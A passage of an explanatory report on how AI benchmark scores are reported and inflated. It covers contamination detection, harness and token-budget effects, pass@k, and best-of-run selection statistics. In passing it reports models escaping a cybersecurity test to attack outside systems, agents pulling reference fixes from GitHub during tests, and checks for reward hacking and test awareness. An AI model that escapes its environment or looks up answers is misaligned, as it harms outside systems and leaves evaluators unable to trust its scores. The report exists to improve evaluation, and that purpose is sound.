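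A clean result may also mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a formula for the smallest leak that a detector can reliably find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the detector's strength, which is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The formula assumes a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of catching a real leak and plenty of clean questions for comparison. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the smallest leak that a detector of strength 0.5 could find is about 35% of the questions, so it would usually miss a leak of 20. For the 5,000 problems in MATH, the same detector could find a leak of about 7%. These figures are rough, because the formula was unreliable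 for small samples in Shihab and colleagues' own experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports "no contamination detected" also state the detection method and the level of access to the model.

Newer detectors may be better. The one in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) needs only a model's outputs. It identified 116 of 129 datasets that models had been trained on, and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they had not. It did about as well on models that had later been trained further, finding 81 of 90. But its datasets include whole collections, such as scientific papers and 2025 patents, which are probably easier to tell apart than two halves of one benchmark.

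*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines a popular test in which a model is given the beginning of a question and must complete it. When models were given 80% of the text, the test flagged 8.6% of questions they could not have seen in training. The test also detected almost no recall in models built from ones it had heavily flagged. A positive result from a carefully calibrated detector is useful evidence of leakage, but a negative result reveals little about the training data.

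### Leaked items, similar tasks and answers found during the test

Even a perfect search for leaked items would miss other ways in which a model can get help. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the safeguard it defeats:

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What can prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
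| Direct | The test item, in any wording | – | Keeping items private, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The source of the item, such as a published medical case | Keeping items private | Tracing sources, or writing items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Tracing sources | Asking about outcomes unknown when training data ended |
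| Distributional | Many other items of the same pattern | Writing new items after training | Changing names and numbers, or generating new versions |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | All checks on training data | Isolating the test and reading the transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. When two outside coders used the contamination types to classify documents such as system cards, they often disagreed about acquired contamination, usually over whether that type applied at all. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules but have not yet tested them.

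Training on similar tasks belongs mostly to the distributional type. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's score on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the half with duplicates. In another experiment, they trained three models on a more realistic amount, four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data.

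Gains like these can be narrow or broad. The first experiment did not improve Olmo 3's score on a related set of detective puzzles, though the model was close to guessing on that set anyway. But when Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on duplicates of MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%, so it had probably learned something useful about programming. Training on similar tasks is not cheating, but readers need to know about it to judge how far a score generalizes beyond the benchmark, and an overlap check may not detect it.

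Acquired contamination depends on the particular test run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels by what a search returns: links that name the benchmark, pages that give helpful context about the question, or pages with both the question and its answer. The answer can also already be in the test environment, like the later code histories that Epoch AI deletes for SWE-bench Verified. In rare cases, a model breaks out of the environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked outside systems, though accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

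A developer's statement about its training data doesn't show whether a model looked up the answers during the test. Whoever runs the test, inside or outside the company, has to report whether the model had internet access, what they blocked or deleted, and whether anyone checked the transcripts.

### Comparing with new questions

Instead of searching for leaks, researchers can write new questions and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, using a private imitation called GSM1k. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 13% in some model families. The method is still useful, although those models are now obsolete.

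A weakness of testing models on newly written questions is that the new questions may be harder than the old ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes that benchmark authors instead set aside a random part of the questions before release. Any difference in difficulty between the two parts would then be due to chance. Four of the best-known benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, have no questions set aside in this way.

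Spiesberger and colleagues' results show a limit of this approach. Training on similar tasks raised scores on both halves of MuSR, so comparing the halves would have shown no sign of a problem. They recommend also reporting a different benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private questions also make a result harder for others to verify.

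### What developers should disclose

This evidence supports six disclosures about training data for each benchmark score:

- the share of test items that overlap with the training data, with the search method and the threshold, because different rules can give opposite answers for the same question;
- separate scores for the overlapping items and the clean ones;
- the date on which the data for each stage of training ends, so that readers can tell whether the model could have seen the items or the outcomes they ask about;
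- who at the company had access to the test items and answers, a concern in the FrontierMath dispute;
- whether the model trained on tasks built to resemble the benchmark;
- the score on a held-out set of similar difficulty, or a statement that none exists.

Separate scores for overlapping and clean questions let a reader estimate how much the overlap raised the overall score. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 500 questions overlap with the training data, and a model solves 36 of those and 322 of the other 460. It scores 90% on the overlapping questions, 70% on the clean ones and 71.6% overall. If the two groups are equally hard, the overlap added at most 1.6 points to the overall score.

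But the groups may not be equally hard. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, which would exaggerate the effect of overlap. On MuSR, they found that duplicates of some items also raised scores on the rest, which would understate it. The clean score therefore does not reliably correct for overlap and is best read alongside the held-out comparison.

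Some researchers try to recover a model's true score by suppressing memorized answers as the model writes. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected average can match that of a clean model, one that never saw the test data, even though no question has the right difficulty. This happens when the correction makes half the questions too hard for the model and leaves the other half too easy by the same amount. A matching average therefore doesn't show that the correction worked, and such a correction can't replace the disclosures.

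Developers can disclose overlap with a benchmark even if they consider their training data a trade secret. An overlap rate reveals very little about a dataset, and a company can state that it built tasks to resemble a benchmark without describing them. If a company still refuses, Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form offers a reasonable compromise. It accepts "unknown" as an answer but asks whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the company is withholding the information, so readers can distinguish secrecy from neglect. Readers should also not treat a developer that reports overlap as worse than one that reports nothing. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published it.

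Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran their similarity search on 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, in about two days on eight H100 chips. A hundred times as much text would take about 1,600 chip-days, or less than two days on 1,000 chips, plus the work of checking the matches. Frontier training sets are larger still, but a simple n-gram search needs less compute, and a developer could search a sample if it disclosed the sample's size. Small developers could do the same or answer "nobody checked".

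Because there is no agreed threshold, a developer can choose the rule that makes its model look cleanest. Two companies' overlap rates are comparable only if they used the same rule on similar data. Still, a developer can publish results under both a strict rule and a loose one, including the clean score for each. Readers need both scores if they differ a lot, but if they barely differ, the choice of threshold matters little for that claim.

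## Experiments on tools, effort and attempts

A developer can change a model's score without changing the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats the score as depending on six things besides the model: the tasks, the information the model sees, the environment it works in, the harness, the budget, and the protocol, which is the procedure for using that budget. Researchers can measure the effect of each by varying it with the same model.

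### Changing the harness

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares models in shared harnesses on nine benchmarks, including this one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the shared harness for CORE-Bench Hard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%.

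The leaderboard team confirmed the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They also found that the automatic grader had rejected correct answers to eight tasks and that one task had become impossible. After they fixed this, the score was 95%. The harness therefore added 36 points and the grading fixes 17. Before those fixes, four models had these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
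|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 9 points in CORE-Agent but trailed it by 36 in Claude Code. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models for Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models. Each score comes from a single run, so chance could explain why Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a 9-point drop. Chance is much less likely to explain why Opus 4.5 solved 16 more.

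An agent can get different results when the same run is repeated, and most harness comparisons don't control for this. Liu and Han (2026) did so in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal harness with a command line as its only tool). On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best.

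Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode does not resume a reply that hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

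Access to one tool can matter more than the choice of harness. In early runs where agents could use the web, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the human fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

Other comparisons of whole harnesses have also found small effects. METR (2026) measured time horizons for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither differed significantly from the result in METR's own general-purpose harnesses. METR points out that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still sometimes ended a run by offering further help. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in three harness settings on 36 AI research tasks.

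These results cast some doubt on the argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the choice between comparable frontier models. One of its examples is SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, while moving Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code added 9.5 points. By contrast, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed runs of coding agents and found that, among models and harnesses that appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%.

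The two findings are compatible if the second group of models varied more in performance, because the same harness effect makes up a larger share of the total variation in scores when the models are nearly equal. The effect of the harness also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values for closer agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, although the second figure is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577).

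One harness feature with a plausible direct effect is *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long interaction with a summary so the model does not run out of room. It helped GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's comparison on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. Liu and Han's results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In one run of Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, 11 of 45 attempts ran out of room, but most of these were on tasks the model also failed in the other two harnesses.

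### Changing the reasoning effort

More reasoning does not reliably improve a score. In 21,730 agent runs with nine models, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy more often than not. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. The two models are small and old by now, but Anthropic recently found that Fable 5.1 scored best on FrontierCode at medium effort.

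The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. A developer that reports only "maximum effort" may therefore understate its model's performance.

### Raising the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has done much of the research on token budgets. When it raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still improving at 100 million.

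AISI researchers later tested whether this happens outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), they gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model had five runs at each task in each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the larger budget.

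| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems. The small gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro partly reflect a high starting point, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

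A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the system can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved once a model made a correct submission, so a larger budget could only add solved tasks. One AISI cyber range would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model. Low budgets tend to cut off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer.

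McFadyen and colleagues check for this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million. The growth rate is 3/log10(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the 43% is a lower bound. A rate below 1 point is treated as a plateau. Even a plateau applies only to the harness and protocol tested, since a better harness might raise the score.

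The token budget can also change the apparent rate of progress. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

But even when a score is a lower bound on what a system can produce, users may get worse results. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it was not. A programmer can get such feedback by running tests, but a person with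 a difficult medical or historical question usually has no answer key.

### Allowing more attempts

Evaluators can also let a model start again from scratch. For one task, with a chance p of success in each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator does not know p. In practice, the evaluator makes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, counts the successes, c, and estimates

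pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting 3/10 into the first formula gives 83%, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average. The benchmark score is the average estimate across all tasks.

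Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each task, and another has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but the first has a pass@5 of 83% and the second only 49%, because extra attempts don't help on tasks it can never solve.

The result of majority voting, which xAI used in its Grok 3 chart, depends on whether the model gives the same wrong answer across attempts. Ties in the table are broken at random.

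| Scoring rule | 30% chance on every task | 60% on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 30% |
| pass@5 | 83% | 49% |
| Majority of 5, wrong answers all different | 54% | 46% |
| Majority of 5, wrong answers all the same | 16% | 34% |

Voting can thus lower a score, which pass@k never does. But a user can take a vote without knowing the right answer, while pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude, while majority voting levelled off after several hundred attempts.

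Readers cannot tell from the total number of tokens how many attempts a model had. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. On the three benchmarks where the model worked with tools, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

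### Cost per solved task

Repeated attempts and large budgets cost money, so a success rate is easier to interpret next to the *cost per solved task*, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost roughly $10 on average. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. An attacker might be willing to pay that for a working break-in, so a model with a 5% success rate could still be dangerous.

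The leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists the total cost of each run, without discounts for reused text. Dividing by the number of solved tasks, before the manual grading fixes, gives:

| Model and harness | Tasks solved (of 45) | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 35 | $87.16 | $2.49 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 28 | $68.33 | $2.44 |
| Opus 4.1, Claude Code | 19 | $331.79 | $17.46 |
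| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 9 | $12.55 | $1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HAL Generalist Agent | 4 | $2.05 | $0.51 |

The system with the lowest cost per solved task solves only four tasks, so this measure can't replace the success rate. The cost is also an average, and spending more won't solve a task the model cannot do.

Harnesses with similar success rates may differ a lot in cost. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

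### A standard harness or a tuned one

Some evaluators prefer to run every model in one standard harness, and others to tune the harness to each model. AISI measured time horizons using the same simple harness for every model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but it keeps them comparable. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

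The case for tuning is that a standard harness may suit some models better than others. Developers can train a model to work well in their own product. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. The leaderboard team had assumed it could swap models freely within a harness, but began to reconsider after the Opus 4.5 result.

The disagreement is largely about which claim the score should support. A standard harness supports a comparison of models, but only within that harness, as the reversal between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 shows. A tuned harness supports a claim about the most a system can do. For a customer choosing a product, the useful score is the one from that product's harness.

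*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also accepts a third design, in which evaluators run every model in every harness and report how often the ranking changes. This is the most informative option and the most expensive, since seven models and three harnesses make 21 combinations before any reruns. For a launch announcement, a reasonable minimum is one score in the developer's harness and one in a public harness that its competitors also use. This would let a company keep the details of its own harness private while still giving readers a score they can compare.

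### Elicitation disclosures

In May 2026, OpenAI recommended six kinds of information for third-party evaluation reports. The same information is just as necessary in a developer's own announcements. The last column of the table lists what else the experiments suggest a developer should state.

| Item | What OpenAI recommends | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates the most a system can do, or tests safeguards | For a comparison, whether every system had the same harness and budget |
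| Task content | Enough detail to show which skills the tasks test | Whether the model learns during the test if an answer is correct |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Harness version, internet access and any compaction |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where it applies, cost per solved task | Scores at several budgets, and whether the score was still rising at the largest |
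| Elicitation methods | Harness choices, and how closely the test matches the claim | How several attempts became one score, and which settings the developer tried and discarded |
| Validity checks | How evaluators looked for contamination, refusals, reward hacking and models noticing the test, and how this affected the score | The result of at least one rerun with nothing changed |

In *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record the settings they discard. It also recommends that they tune prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and report the score on the rest. Otherwise the tuning may fit quirks of the test items and inflate the score, even if the model never saw those items in training.

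OpenAI, an interested party, asks evaluators to run its models at least once in its own harness, Codex, and suggests Codex CLI as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. The first request is sensible because many customers use the models that way. The second is more doubtful. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but METR notes that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, and a rival's model might do worse in it for that reason alone. OpenAI also did not follow its own advice that September, when it compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in different harnesses. Still, the main items on the list have independent support, since AISI and the leaderboard team found large effects of budget and harness in their own tests.

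Reporting scores at several token budgets need not take much more compute than reporting a score at one. If a developer records how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, a single set of long runs gives the scores for every smaller budget. METR warns that this works only if the model would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it has 100 million tokens may begin with a slow, thorough plan that it would not try with 10 million, so the developer should check one or two smaller budgets with separate runs.

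## The statistics of reporting the best result

When a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes only the top score, that score is true but misleading, because luck varies from run to run and the top run is usually one of the luckier ones.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the true rate, is

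√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points

One run is as likely to land too low as too high. The highest of ten independent runs, however, will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 73%. The average best score keeps rising with more runs, but more and more slowly:

| Independent runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 72.4% |
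| 10 | 73.2% |
| 20 | 73.8% |
| 100 | 75.1% |

This calculation treats every attempt as a separate draw with the same 70% chance, which would be about right if each run used 500 new tasks. In practice the runs reuse the same tasks, and a model solves some of them every time and others never. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Only the mixed cases can make one run score higher than another.

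Suppose the 70% model always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves another 20%, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20%. Its scores then vary by only about 1 point between runs, and the best of ten averages 71.5% instead of 73.2%.

Real agents show the same pattern. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal harness, averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, about half what the formula for independent tasks gives. Its best run scored 32.4%. Other set-ups varied more. Qwen3-32B, in another harness, averaged 23.9% and scored 26.4% in its best run. Across the set-ups, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output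 repeatable, did not remove the variation.

Confirming a small improvement therefore takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on this benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

### Choosing among variants, prompts and benchmarks

Repeated runs of one model differ only by luck. Model variants, prompts and harness settings can also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is probably better than average as well as luckier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the lucky part. Leaving out any error that all the candidates share, it is

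average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten). Suppose the true rates of ten candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and h² is one half. On average, the winner scores 4.4 points above the mean, of which 2.2 points are real and 2.2 are luck.

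The number of candidate scores grows quickly when a developer varies several things at once. Five prompts, four effort settings and five runs of each combination make 100 scores. Even if none of these choices changed the model's true rate of 70%, the best of 100 independent scores would average about 75%.

Task subsets are riskier because they are smaller. If the 500 tasks fall into five categories of 100, the standard error within each category is 4.6 points, and the best category will average about 75% for a model that is equally good at all five. Choosing between metrics such as strict accuracy and accuracy with partial credit gives less room for luck, because both are calculated from the same answers and their random errors are mostly shared. The developer gains mainly by picking the more lenient metric, or the one on which its model compares best with a rival.

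A developer can make its model appear better than an equally good one by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 70% on each of twenty 500-task benchmarks, and all the results are independent. If the developer of one model publishes only its eight best comparisons, its model will probably lead in all eight, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

The International Network recommends scoring models on tasks held back from tuning. Such a score avoids this luck if the developer publishes it regardless of the result. Rerunning the chosen configuration on the tasks used for tuning removes the luck of the particular run, but not the luck of having tasks that happened to suit that configuration.

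That second kind of luck affects public leaderboards even when no developer selects anything, because readers look at whichever model came first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified in *SOTA or Luck?*, using results for 173 models. They drew thousands of random samples from the 500 tasks, reranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they concluded that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two models, was about 0.9 points too high. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the samples.

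In 2025, the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that. Xu and colleagues also checked their correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction cannot account for variants that developers tested but never submitted, because the leaderboard has no record of them.

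### Private variants on LMArena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for such unpublished variants on LMArena. Their data covered 2 million of the site's head-to-head comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. To find private models, they visited the site repeatedly between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

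Singh and colleagues then simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating. With 20 variants, the best rating was about 50 points above the baseline of 1200. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so the result depends heavily on how much variation the simulation assumes.

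In a small experiment on the real site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, a gap that may include a real difference in quality.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this bonus disappears as new votes arrive. A companion document, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, since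 its rules let any provider test variants if the site had capacity.

LMArena is right that finding a better variant is not a statistical error, and its estimate of 11 points is more relevant than a simulation with an assumed spread. But the inflation could exceed 11 points. If the margins for the two Aya copies are 95% intervals, luck alone would put the highest-rated of 50 identical copies about 24 points too high. Finding the best variant helps users only if the company releases it, and Meta announced the rating of a version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could not download.

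Private testing may also help a company by giving it users' conversations with its models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on a mixture with 70% LMArena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to its own site.

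Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every variant's score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The site, now called Arena, did neither. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still lets providers test several variants and see the results privately, but only models available to the public can appear on the leaderboard.

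The new votes should remove most of the luck from a released model's rating. But readers still do not learn how many variants a company tried, and the company can announce a preliminary score on launch day, when the score gets the most attention.

### What an error bar covers

Some developers print an error bar next to a score, often a 95% confidence interval. If an evaluator repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The 95% figure no longer holds if the developer picks the best of several runs and reports the interval for that run. For the best of ten independent runs, the interval contains the true value only about 78% of the time.

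Even without selection, a reader needs to know which true value the interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two such values. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

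The difference matters because a score contains two kinds of chance, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) also describes. One comes from the choice of questions and the other from the model's varying answers to the same question. With n questions and k runs,

variance of the average score = B / n + W / (n × k)

B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance within a question. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts, because the questions are fixed. The 70% model that is inconsistent on a fifth of the tasks has a B of 0.16 and a W of 0.05, which gives these 95% intervals:

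| Runs averaged | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10 | ±0.6 points | ±3.6 points |

More runs make the score on these 500 tasks very precise, but provide little information about other tasks. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can report either measure, but needs generalized accuracy to claim that a model is "better at coding".

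NIST recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model whose ability is 1 unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population of questions. Averaging p over that population gives the generalized accuracy.

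Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages, but with narrower intervals. It also revealed patterns that don't show up in an average. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, models scored about 83% on questions about tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently.

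The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check. NIST's three benchmarks all consist of questions, whereas agent tests often have fewer tasks and runs. For such sparse data, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends Bayesian methods, which express the uncertainty about every estimate, or methods that assume less about the shape of the data. None of these intervals accounts for contamination, a poor harness or faulty grading.

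### Reliability across repeated runs

An average over many runs does not show whether the model fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to separate NIST guidance on running benchmarks, argued that evaluators should report this too. A company can work around failures on a known set of tasks, but cannot easily plan for failures that change from run to run.

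The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They measured whether each model behaved consistently, handled rewordings and technical faults, recognised when it was likely to fail, and avoided severe errors. For models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy.

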